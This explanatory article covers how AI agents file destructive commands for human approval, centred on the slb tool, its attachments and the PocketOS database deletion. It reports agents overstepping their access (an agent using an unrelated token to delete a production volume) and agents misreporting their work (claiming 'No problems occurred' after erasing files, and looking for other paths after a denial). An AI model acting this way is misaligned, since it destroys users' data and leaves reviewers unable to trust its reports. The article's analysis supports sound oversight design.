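# Attaching files, screenshots and command output to AI action requests for human review

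## How an AI agent asks a person to approve a command

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by issuing commands or tool calls on a computer. An agent tidying a software project might list its files, run the tests, edit some code and delete what the project no longer needs. The AI model itself only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness passes the model's commands to the computer and records them. If a command needs approval, the harness holds it until a person decides whether it should run.

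The commands most worth stopping are destructive ones, which delete, overwrite or shut down something that may be hard to restore. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to a trash folder. `DROP TABLE` removes a table from a database, including its rows and structure. Terraform is a program that creates servers, networks and databases in the cloud from a written description, and `terraform destroy` takes down everything it manages under that description. All of these commands are also routine. Programmers delete build folders every day, and `terraform destroy` is a normal way to get rid of a test environment, so a reviewer can rarely tell from the text of a command alone whether running it would be a mistake.

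An action request is a record of one command that the agent wants to run. The harness or a separate approval tool holds the request until a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer here is a person unless the text says it is an AI model. Some tools let the agent add attachments, which are files, images or command output stored with the request for the reviewer to read. Attachments are meant to reduce both unsafe approvals, where the reviewer approves a request that should have been rejected, and false blocks, where the reviewer rejects one that was harmless and wanted.

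### slb and its two-person rule

The running example is slb, short for Simultaneous Launch Button, an open-source command-line tool that requires a second party to approve an agent's destructive commands. ACFS Academy's *Case Study*, a lesson on a tutorial site for the set of tools that includes slb, traces the idea to a conversation on X on 13 December 2025 about agents that had accidentally deleted Kubernetes nodes, the machines that run a cluster's programs. The tool's author was thinking of the film scene in which two officers must turn their keys together to arm nuclear missiles. A written plan was online about ninety minutes later, and by the end of the day AI agents had built roughly 70% of the tool.

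slb remains a small project and has not become a standard. In March 2026, the software index ecosyste.ms counted 64 stars (user bookmarks) and 10 forks (copies of the code). Its developer merges no outside contributions, citing a lack of "mental bandwidth" to review them, and has AI models look at submissions instead.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent is about to run `rm -rf ./build`, an example from the README, to delete old build files before recompiling. The project's owner may have added a rule to the agent's instruction file that destructive commands must go through slb, but this works only if the agent follows the rule. The owner can also install a hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The hook is a small script that runs before each shell command and either allows the command, asks the user, or blocks it with a message pointing the agent to slb. If slb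 is unavailable, the hook still blocks dangerous commands.

slb then compares the command with a list of patterns and assigns one of four risk tiers.

| Tier | Approvals needed | Automatic approval | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Two or more | Never | `terraform destroy`, `DROP DATABASE`, `rm -rf /` |
| Dangerous | One | Never | `DROP TABLE`, `rm -rf ./build`, `kubectl delete` |
| Caution | None | After 30 seconds | `rm file.txt`, `npm uninstall` |
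| Safe | None | At once | `rm *.log`, `git stash` |

When matching commands, slb strips prefixes such as `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. It also splits a chain of commands into parts and gives the whole chain the tier of its riskiest part, so putting a harmless `echo` in front of `rm -rf /etc` does not lower the tier. If slb cannot parse a command, it raises the tier by one.

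The tiers are still one author's judgement, and some look debatable. `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which empties a database table but keeps its structure, needs two approvals, while `DROP TABLE`, which removes the whole table, needs one. More importantly, the patterns check the command's text, not what it would delete. `rm -rf ./build` is in the dangerous tier whether the folder holds files the compiler can regenerate in a minute or somebody's only copy of their results, so the reviewer has to work out which it is.

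Next, slb writes the request to a small database inside the project folder and marks it as pending. The record holds the command, its tier, the name of the requesting agent, the time, and the number of approvals so far and still required. It also carries a written justification in four parts. The README illustrates them with a request to run `rm -rf /etc`, which would delete the folder where a Unix-like system keeps its configuration:

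- Reason, or why the agent wants to run the command: an emergency cleanup.
- Expected effect, or what the command will do: remove the configuration files.
- Goal, or what the agent is trying to achieve: reset the state of the system.
- Safety argument, or why the risk is acceptable: a backup exists in S3, Amazon's storage service.

The agent requesting approval writes all four parts itself. The case for approving this command depends entirely on the last one, and a reviewer who reads only the justification has to trust the agent about the backup. slb lets the agent supplement these four parts with attachments, which can be files, images or command output. Here, a listing of the backup's contents would give the reviewer something to check. What the reviewer receives depends largely on how diligent the agent is. In the README's quick-start example, the agent supplies only a reason.

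The reviewer may be a person or another agent. slb's documentation mostly describes review by agents. Many agents work in parallel terminals, and one of them lists the pending requests, opens the details, and approves with a comment or rejects with a reason. The README recommends a reviewer that runs on a different AI model from the requester, and the owner can require this. People can use a terminal dashboard that puts critical requests at the top and has one key for approval and another for rejection. If no one answers in time (30 minutes in the sample configuration), slb by default escalates the request to humans. In an emergency, a person can bypass the procedure, and slb logs the bypass.

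By default, a single rejection blocks the command, no matter how many approvals it has. But the owner can name trusted agents that can approve their own requests after a delay, which is five minutes in the README's sample. This exempts only those agents from the two-person rule.

The README's sample notification for a new request contains the command, the tier, the justification and a ready-made line for approving it, but no attachments. The documented way to see attachments is to run a separate command, `slb show`, with an option that includes them, so a reviewer can approve a request without opening them.

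skills.sh's *SLB*, a shorter guide meant for agents to load, lists five checks that slb makes before an approved command runs: the request is marked as approved, the approval has not expired, the command has not changed, it still belongs to the same tier, and no other agent has already claimed the request. The command then runs in the requesting agent's own shell, with that shell's cloud credentials and database connections. slb's background process verifies approvals but does not run commands, and the documentation compares it to a notary. After the command runs, slb records whether it succeeded, failed or timed out. slb's author presents the tool as one layer of protection among several, not as a substitute for backups or for credentials that limit what the agent can delete.

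### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

An agent may question a user to get approval or to get missing information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes the two in 156 short scenarios. In each, a model sees a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, then picks one of four responses. ACT means the agent has the permission and information it needs. ASK means the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first. REQUEST means a fact needed for the task is missing. REFUSE means the agent should not take the action for some other reason, such as harm.

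The labels are easy to confuse, because an action request in the sense used above is Pochampally's ASK, not a REQUEST. An agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" needs permission, while one that asks which of two files with the same name the user meant needs a fact that permission can't supply. An agent can also know every fact and still lack permission. If a user tells it to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder, it can reasonably move a generated thumbnail to the Trash, from which the user can restore it for 30 days. It still needs permission to delete the thumbnail permanently, even though the user's words are the same and it knows exactly which file to remove.

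The distinction matters for a tool whose reviewers can only say yes or no. In a follow-up, models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and whenever one stopped to ask a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval and let it continue. Of 120 simple permission questions, 117 then led to the proposed tool call. The call followed much less often when the model had asked for information along with permission (75.0%), offered an alternative (65.0%) or asked about timing (33.3%). Most of these failures seem to involve questions that a yes does not answer. An agent should therefore get any facts it needs before it files an action request, and a reviewer who finds a fact missing does better to reject with a reason than to approve.

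People also find the line hard to draw. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and they agreed more on whether the agent should act at all (an alpha of .543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on which of the four responses was right (.437). The definitions are still useful, but three students' labels on invented scenarios are weak evidence of what users in general want.

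In the same experiment, all ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to do the task than when they judged a proposed action; for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the drop is a reason to prefer a hook in the harness over relying on the agent to decide when to ask. However, three of the models followed explicit written rules with 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy, and "destructive commands go through slb" is an explicit rule. That rule probably works most of the time, which is not very reassuring for commands like `terraform destroy`.

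### What the reviewer gets to see

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises people who build agents to give reviewers the proposed action together with the agent's chain of reasoning, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences. The builder should store all of this before notifying the reviewer, and make it available in the same interface where the reviewer approves or denies the action. AWS lists showing only the proposed action as a common mistake, because it turns review into "a formality".

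A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, gives a slightly different list: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment, and the execution history (what the agent has done so far). AWS also warns against showing reviewers too much. An agent's prompts, tool outputs and retrieved documents soon add up to more than anyone will read, so AWS advises builders to organise the context around the factors that decide the case. This is a vendor's professional advice, not backed by experiments, but it is specific about what a yes/no prompt leaves out.

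Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a component of the Strands agent-building toolkit that pauses an agent before a tool call. In a terminal, the person sees a single line with the tool's name, such as `delete_files`, its input, and "(y/n)". The input shows which files would be deleted, but not why the agent wants to delete them, whether another program still uses them, or whether a copy exists. The confirmation step in Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, is similarly minimal. It returns the function's name and parameter values and leaves the builder's application to present them.

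A prompt like this can be enough when the approver set the task a minute ago and has watched the agent since. AWS recommends the Bedrock confirmation step for roughly that situation, where the application's user is also the approver. A reviewer who hasn't followed the task has much less information for judging the request.

Strands Agents also has an optional trust mode, in which a person can answer "t" instead of "y" to let the same tool run without a prompt for the rest of the session. Someone who reviews a list of temporary files and types "t" also approves the deletion of any other files the agent names during that session, unless the builder has set the deletion tool to always prompt. AWS advises against approvals that cover every future operation of a type with no limit on the parameters.

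slb gives its reviewers more than that. The command and the four-part justification cover the action, the agent's reasoning and the expected consequences, all in the agent's own words. What they lack from AWS's list is the data sources, and in slb those can reach the reviewer only if the agent attaches them.

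## What a reviewer needs to know about a destructive command

Destructive commands are harder to review than code because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the resulting code. If an agent drops a database table, for example, the project's source files don't change. The reviewer has to judge the effects before the command runs, usually from very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of current AI products and finds that most show only the raw command on one line. Some products have more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, but use them for file edits, not commands.

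To judge a command, a reviewer needs to answer five questions:

- What exactly is the target?
- What else will the command affect?
- What is there now, and what is it worth?
- Can anyone restore it?
- Did the user ask for this?

### What the command text leaves open

The same command can affect different things depending on where it runs. `rm -rf ./build` deletes the `build` folder in the agent's current folder. `kubectl delete` removes something from a Kubernetes cluster, which is usually set in a configuration file that the command doesn't mention. slb runs approved commands in the requesting agent's own shell, so `DROP TABLE users` could delete test accounts when run in one terminal and every real customer account when run in another. slb's check for changes after approval wouldn't catch a switched database connection, because the text of the command would stay the same.

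A command can also name a specific target that the agent only guessed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about an AI model that approves commands in place of the user, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer would have seen a command naming one job, with no sign that the agent had guessed.

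Sometimes an expert can spot the mistake in the text of the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands an unescaped tilde to that directory's path.

Side effects are harder to see. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, just as `make clean` runs whatever the project's author listed under that name. Other effects come later. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose checklist largely matches the questions above and includes whether a command sets something up to run at a later install, build, commit or startup. A person reading one line at a prompt could easily miss that, since nothing harmful happens when the command itself runs.

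The reviewer also needs to know what the command would destroy if it ran now. `git reset --hard` restores a project's files to their last saved version in Git, the system most programmers use to keep a history of their code, and discards any edits made since. That destroys nothing if there are no such edits, but it destroys a day's work if the user has been editing since breakfast without saving a version. The command's text is the same in both cases, but running `git status` first would show which one applies. Often only a person knows how valuable the files are. A listing can show that a folder holds 40 spreadsheets from last year, but not whether the accountant still needs them.

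Restoring the data depends on having a copy, and the command doesn't show whether one exists. Zhong and colleagues looked at reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. slb can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the current state before it runs an approved command. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, that copy can include the affected files, the state of a Git project and the written descriptions of Kubernetes resources. Databases and cloud servers aren't listed, so someone reviewing `DROP TABLE` or `terraform destroy` shouldn't count on slb to undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

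Finally, a command can be permitted and still not be what the user wanted. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a Git project). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

AI reviewers get this wrong too. Anthropic tested its AI approver on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said had authorised the action. Although this is a small number of cases, it is a reason to show the reviewer the user's actual words, because an agent that has misread an instruction will probably repeat the misreading in its summary.

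### The PocketOS deletion

A widely reported incident shows how much these questions can matter. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI agent deleted the live production database these firms depended on, on 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane explains that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It was running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. The key part was `volumeDelete(volumeId: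 "3d2c42fb-...")`. The deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume erased both the production database and the volume's backups. Railway's *Backups* lists this among the feature's limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

Railway's version differs somewhat. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and its chief executive told Crane so by 27 April. Crane had published his account before the recovery, and his description of the backups matches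 Railway's documentation.

Nobody reviewed the command. Railway's system carried out any request with a valid token, and according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agent's configuration didn't enforce manual approval for irreversible commands. The incident therefore doesn't show how well people review requests, but we can still use it to test the five questions by imagining that the agent had needed approval and asking which facts would have led a reviewer to reject the request.

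The agent would probably have described the deletion as safe. When Crane asked it to explain afterwards, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. An AI model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. But if the agent had filled in slb's four-part justification based on that assumption, it would have given a credential mismatch as the reason, the removal of a staging volume as the expected effect, and production being unaffected as the safety argument. A reviewer couldn't have spotted the error from the command alone, because the volume's ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show which environment it belongs to.

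The reviewer most needed to know what that ID referred to. If the agent had looked it up and attached a result showing a production volume with the customer database on it, almost any reviewer would have rejected the request, even without knowing anything about backups.

A reviewer who still believed that the volume was expendable would have needed to know whether the deletion could be undone. At the time, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. A reviewer who knew Railway only from its website could reasonably but wrongly have believed the command was reversible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

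Disaster backups existed, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a backup exists, whether someone has confirmed that they can restore the data from it, and how long that would take.

Whether data can be recovered can also depend on how it was deleted. In a Railway support forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS after a command had wiped the contents of a production database. The reply called the two cases "very different" because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for volume deletions.

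Someone who knew the agent's task might not have needed any of this. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and deleting a disk is an odd way to fix a credential mismatch. The token was another warning sign, since Crane had created it to manage web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. A reviewer could have seen both warning signs without any attachment, from the user's instruction and the record of the agent's actions so far.

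slb as it comes probably wouldn't have stopped this command. The default patterns in its README cover file deletion, SQL, Git, Kubernetes and some cloud tools, but not a deletion request sent to Railway with the general-purpose program `curl`. The README's examples put a command with no dangerous pattern in the safe tier, which needs no review. PocketOS would have had to add a pattern of its own, and that would have required someone to think of this danger beforehand.

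### Reports of agents damaging files

PocketOS is a single case that became famous because it was so dramatic. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

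Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define these categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

User review was a factor in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched to a mode that allows every action without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

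One of the researchers' examples of an uninformative prompt comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex requested approval for a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. The user approved the script and told Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A person could approve this because they understand the task, without working out what the script does.

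An attachment might have helped in some of the 31 cases, but it can't help someone who has turned off the prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that users who face many uninformative prompts give up and allow everything, though a collection of reports can't establish this. Their remedy is a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them.

These numbers also don't measure how often bad approvals happen, because people post about an agent that wiped their files and not about the prompts they approved without trouble. The reports are better evidence of what can go wrong, including with the agent's own account of its actions. In 68% of the cases where the reports record how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A reviewer should be wary of relying on the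 "expected effect" an agent writes in its request.

An attachment has to be worth the time it takes to read. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing what their tools showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload.

### When an attachment is worth reading

An attachment is worth reading only if it could change the reviewer's decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies a similar rule to medical tests, which it considers useful only if the result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies it to AI systems that can ask questions, where an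 answer has no positive value as information if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the quality of its options.

In the PocketOS case, a single line identifying the volume as production would have given the reviewer a reason to approve or reject the deletion, whereas a log of the credential error would have been accurate and relevant to the agent's task but no help with that decision.

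A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let p be the probability that the command is harmful, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of a false block. Approving has an expected cost of pL. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1−p)C, because blocking a command is a mistake only if it was harmless. The reviewer should therefore approve if

pL < (1−p)C.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of requests like this one are harmful (p = 0.02), that a harmful one takes 1,000 minutes to repair (L = 1,000), and that a false block wastes 10 minutes (C = 10). The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 minutes from approving and 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 minutes from rejecting. Without more information, the reviewer should reject, even though the command is 98% likely to be harmless.

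Now suppose that the agent can attach the result of a check that flags 90% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones. It's easiest to see what this does by imagining 10,000 such requests:

- 200 are harmful. The check flags 180 of them and misses 20.
- 9,800 are harmless. The check flags 490 of them and passes 9,310.

Of the 9,330 requests with a clean result, 20 are harmful, so a clean result lowers p from 0.02 to about 0.002. Approving then loses an average of about 2.1 minutes, compared with 10 for rejecting, so the reviewer should approve. After a flag, p rises to about 0.27, so the reviewer should reject.

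A reviewer who follows the check approves the 20 harmful commands it missed, which loses 20,000 minutes, and rejects the 490 harmless ones it flagged, which loses 4,900. The average loss is about 2.5 minutes per request, compared with 9.8 for rejecting everything. The check therefore saves about 7.3 minutes per request before counting the time to read it, so it is worth reading if that takes one minute but not if it takes ten.

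The same check can be useless when the stakes are different. This table keeps p, C and the check's accuracy the same and changes only the loss:

| Loss from a harmful command | Without the check | After a clean result | After a flag | Average saving before reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Approve | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| 100 minutes | Approve | Approve | Reject | 1.3 minutes |
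| 1,000 minutes | Reject | Approve | Reject | 7.3 minutes |
| 100,000 minutes | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |

If the possible loss is 20 minutes of work, it is too small for a flag to change the decision. If it is 100,000 minutes, most of a year's work for one person, even a clean result doesn't justify approval. The check would have to catch more than 99.5% of harmful commands for a clean result to be enough. A confirmed backup could be more useful because it reduces the possible loss. If someone could restore everything in 100 minutes, the second row of the table would apply, where approval is the default.

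The initial probability matters in the same way. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they added two more thresholds for when an imperfect test is available. Without testing, the doctor should rule out the disease below the lower threshold and treat the patient above the upper one. In the main example, the check can change the reviewer's decision only if p is between about 0.06% and 8.7%. Whatever the check shows, the reviewer should approve below that range and reject above it.

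An agent can use similar reasoning to decide whether to ask a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a human first. If the diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

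A reviewer won't know p precisely, and the possible loss may be even less certain. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would have been a minor nuisance if it could be undone and a disaster if no copy survived. The calculation is still useful for seeing which uncertainty matters. If the reviewer would reject the command even after the most reassuring result they could expect, they can reject it now without the attachment.

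The loss from a false block also depends on the tool. When Anthropic's AI approver blocks a command, it tells the agent to look for a safer way. Anthropic reports that a false block leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path, so the loss is small. But rejection doesn't always prevent harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents by design look for alternative paths after a denial. The formula assigns no loss to rejecting a harmful command, which is too optimistic if the agent then does the same damage with a different command. The calculation also assumes that the check's error rates apply to the request under review, and a clean result is weaker evidence if the agent chose which checks to show.

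## What files, screenshots and command output can each show

slb accepts three types of attachment, which the README on Ecosyste.ms lists along with the flags that create them:

| Type | Flag | What slb stores | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | `--attach` | The file's contents | A copy of stored content |
| `image` | `--attach` | A screenshot or diagram | Usually a picture of what a screen displayed |
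| `command_output` | `--attach-cmd` | The text a command printed | A system's response to a query |

The agent adds the `--attach` flag when it files the request, as in `slb request "DROP TABLE users" --reason "..." --attach ./schema.sql`. The reviewer opens the attachments with `slb show <request-id> --with-attachments`. slb encodes file contents in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 isn't encryption, so anyone can decode it.

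A file shows what a person or program once wrote, which may not match what is running now. A screenshot shows what one program displayed at one moment. Command output shows how a system responded when slb ran the command, so it is usually the most direct evidence of the current state of a database or cluster. slb runs the command before anyone has approved the request, so the agent should choose a command that only reads data.

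Files, screenshots and command output differ from the agent's own explanation. If an agent writes that production won't be affected, the reviewer has only the agent's word for it. An attached database query result comes from the database, although the agent chose which query to run.

But the type that slb assigns doesn't guarantee this. If an agent writes "a backup exists" in a file called `backup-report.md` and attaches it, the file only repeats the agent's justification. So does the output of `echo "backup verified"`, because `echo` prints whatever text the agent gives it. Before treating an attachment as evidence, a reviewer should check who wrote the file or which command produced the output.

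### The examples in slb's documentation

The README has one example of each type. All three attachments are useful, but none of them gives a reviewer enough information to approve the command.

For example, an agent might attach the file `schema.sql` to a request to run `DROP TABLE users`. A schema file defines the tables in a database, so the reviewer might learn that `users` has columns for names, email addresses and encrypted passwords. If the file covers the whole database, it may also show that an `orders` table refers to `users`, which helps the reviewer judge what else the command will affect. But the schema doesn't show whether the table has no rows or two million. The file also isn't tied to a particular database, so it can't show whether the agent's shell connects to the test database or the production one.

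The agent could close both gaps by querying the database through the same connection it would use for the deletion. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, it could attach the output of this command:

`psql -c "SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), count(*) FROM users"`

The result is one row containing the database's name, the server's address and the number of rows in the table. The address matters because a team may use the same database name for testing and production. A reviewer has good reason to approve the request if the output shows a test server and 12 rows, but to reject it if the output shows the production server and 48,000 rows.

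The README's image example attaches `dashboard.png` to the command `kubectl delete deployment`. (A real command would also name the deployment.) Kubernetes uses a deployment to keep a set number of copies of a program running, so deleting the deployment shuts the program down. A dashboard like this typically charts the program's load. If the load has been zero for a month, probably nobody is using the program.

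If the agent captures only the chart, the image may omit the cluster's name and the dates. The flat line could then belong to a different cluster, or cover only the last hour of a program that does all its work on Sundays. The agent should capture the whole window, including the cluster's name, the time range and any filters. It should also attach the output of `kubectl config current-context`, which prints the name of the configuration entry that `kubectl` is using. With both, the reviewer can check that the cluster on the dashboard is the one the command would change.

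The command output example is the best of the three because the evidence comes from the same program that would delete the resources. When requesting approval for `terraform destroy`, the agent attaches the output of `terraform plan -destroy`, a dry run that lists every resource Terraform would remove without removing any of them. The output ends with a total, such as "0 to add, 0 to change, 14 to destroy". A reviewer might see that the 14 resources include a database called `analytics` with 500 GB of storage.

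The plan doesn't show whether anyone needs those 500 GB. An empty test database and a company's only copy of its sales history appear in the same format. Some details do help a reviewer judge whether the data could be recovered. For a database on Amazon's cloud, for example, the plan includes the `skip_final_snapshot` setting, which determines whether Amazon saves a last copy before deleting the database. The agent could add a dated list of existing copies.

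The value of the data is harder to establish, and the best thing to attach is usually a message from its owner. slb requires two approvals for `terraform destroy`, but a second reviewer doesn't help much if both see the same plan and neither knows what the database is for.

### When to attach an image and when to attach text

An image is better evidence when the decision depends on how something looks. GitHub (2026) lists a bug in a user interface, a rendered result and an error on screen as examples. It announced an `--attach` flag for `gh`, its command-line tool, that uploads an image or video to a bug report, a proposed code change or a comment. Until then, `gh` could only write text, so users had to drag the file into the comment box in a browser. Agents that work in a terminal can also use the flag.

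Images also work well for charts. Microsoft explains in its documentation for an AI agent that helps engineers investigate cloud outages that engineers who describe a dashboard in words or paste in the raw text lose the visual context, which often contains the clue. Those engineers are attaching material for the agent to read, but the same reasoning applies when an agent attaches material for people. A week of readings taken once a minute is 10,080 numbers. Hardly anyone would find a spike by reading through them, but it would be obvious in a chart.

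Images can also show what files contain. Suppose an agent wants to delete 60 photos that it considers duplicates. A list of names and sizes can't show whether two files are the same picture or two shots taken a second apart, but a page of thumbnails might. If the agent claims that the files are exact copies, it can attach their checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents. Matching codes from a modern checksum are much stronger evidence than thumbnails that look alike.

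Text is better than screenshots for searching, exact comparison and copying. A reviewer can search a 400-line Terraform plan for the word "database" in a second, but has to read every line of a screenshot. In the PocketOS case, a reviewer would have needed to compare the volume ID in the command with the IDs in Railway's records. They could have pasted the ID from text into a search box instead of retyping a long string of letters and digits from a screenshot, where they could easily have mistaken a 6 for a b. Text also works with the screen readers that many blind people use. Because slb is a terminal tool, a reviewer may need to open another program to see an image.

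A screenshot of a terminal is usually a poor choice because the reviewer can't search the text, and anything that has scrolled out of the window is missing. `--attach-cmd` gives the reviewer the output as text. For a chart, it often helps to attach both the image and the few exact figures that matter, such as the number of requests the program handled in the past month.

### What people do with screenshots and recordings

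In two recent studies, people used screenshots or recordings to check an agent's work. They judged what the agent was doing or had already done, not whether to allow a destructive command, so the results apply only indirectly to action requests.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Its window shows the agent's text updates on one side and a live view of the agent's browser on the other. Twelve people each tried the system for an hour, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, saving a list of tuna recipes to a file and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money.

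To understand what the agent had done, six of the twelve participants read its text, six looked at screenshots and seven watched the live view, and some used more than one. The researchers report a preference for visual evidence, but the result is weak because it reflects four people who preferred the visual elements and one who preferred text. One participant liked screenshots because they made it easy to catch up after losing concentration. Two found them repetitive and hard to connect to what the agent was trying to do, and five wanted the relevant parts of the page marked.

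That suggests attaching one or two marked screenshots instead of a long series. But any marks the agent adds are part of its explanation. A red box around a "Backup enabled" switch draws the reviewer's attention away from a warning elsewhere on the page.

People who have screenshots available may not use them well. One participant read the agent's summary first and opened the screenshots only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but it would miss any error hidden by a convincing summary. Another trusted the agent's answer despite noticing that its aquarium prices came from an unofficial website. Mozannar and colleagues didn't compare how many errors people caught with and without screenshots, so the study is better evidence of what people like than of what makes them accurate.

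The researchers also used screenshots in an automated test of how well the system completes web tasks. An AI judge received the agent's answer and screenshots of the pages the agent had visited, and the judge's instructions emphasized the screenshots over the agent's text. That is a reasonable rule for human reviewers too, at least when someone other than the agent chose the screenshots.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) used video in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, a study of how well agents repair harm they have caused on a computer, for example by posting something false. Thirty people with programming skills each judged ten cases. For each case, they read a description of the harm, watched videos of two agents trying to fix it and chose the agent that did better. They could look up any command they didn't recognise. The researchers told them to write down only what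 each agent had completed and to ignore failed attempts.

It can be hard to tell from a video whether an action succeeded. One participant wrote that an agent had taken a while to delete a tweet, and added, "I'm not sure if it actually did delete it". A click on "Delete" shows only an attempt, so the viewer also needs to see that the tweet is gone. Other participants considered whether agents had checked their work. One preferred an agent that had confirmed that the processes it tried to stop were no longer running, and another criticised an agent for not testing its fix. The videos also helped participants judge speed. One used it to choose between two otherwise equal agents, which had finished after 13 and 19 seconds.

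This study doesn't show how often people confuse an attempt with a success. It used the written descriptions mainly to check that participants were paying attention, and it doesn't report how many of the descriptions were correct.

The same problem arises in action requests when an agent says it has made a backup before deleting something. A screenshot of a progress bar at 60%, or of the command that starts the backup, shows only that the agent tried to make one. A listing of the finished file with its size and save time is better evidence, and a record of someone restoring data from it is better still.

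Li and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4.1, judge the same repairs from text. It read its own summaries of each step, which covered the state of the desktop, the agent's planned action and the intended outcome. Plans and intentions don't show that an action worked, so a judge has to infer success from the state of the desktop in the next step. An agent's "expected effect" in slb has the same weakness.

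The AI judge and the human participants agreed on which of three versions of the agent was worst, but not on which was best. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the human favourite to the runner-up 56.5% of the time, while the AI judge would prefer it 40.2% of the time. The two versions were too close for this disagreement to mean much. The comparison also can't show whether video is better than text, because the judges differed too.

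The agents didn't choose what these videos show, and their instructions told them not to take screenshots. In slb, the agent decides which image to attach and can leave out one that reflects badly on its work. A recording that the harness makes automatically would be more trustworthy, although it takes longer to review than a single picture. slb has no attachment type for video, but GitHub's new flag accepts it.

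### Passwords and private data

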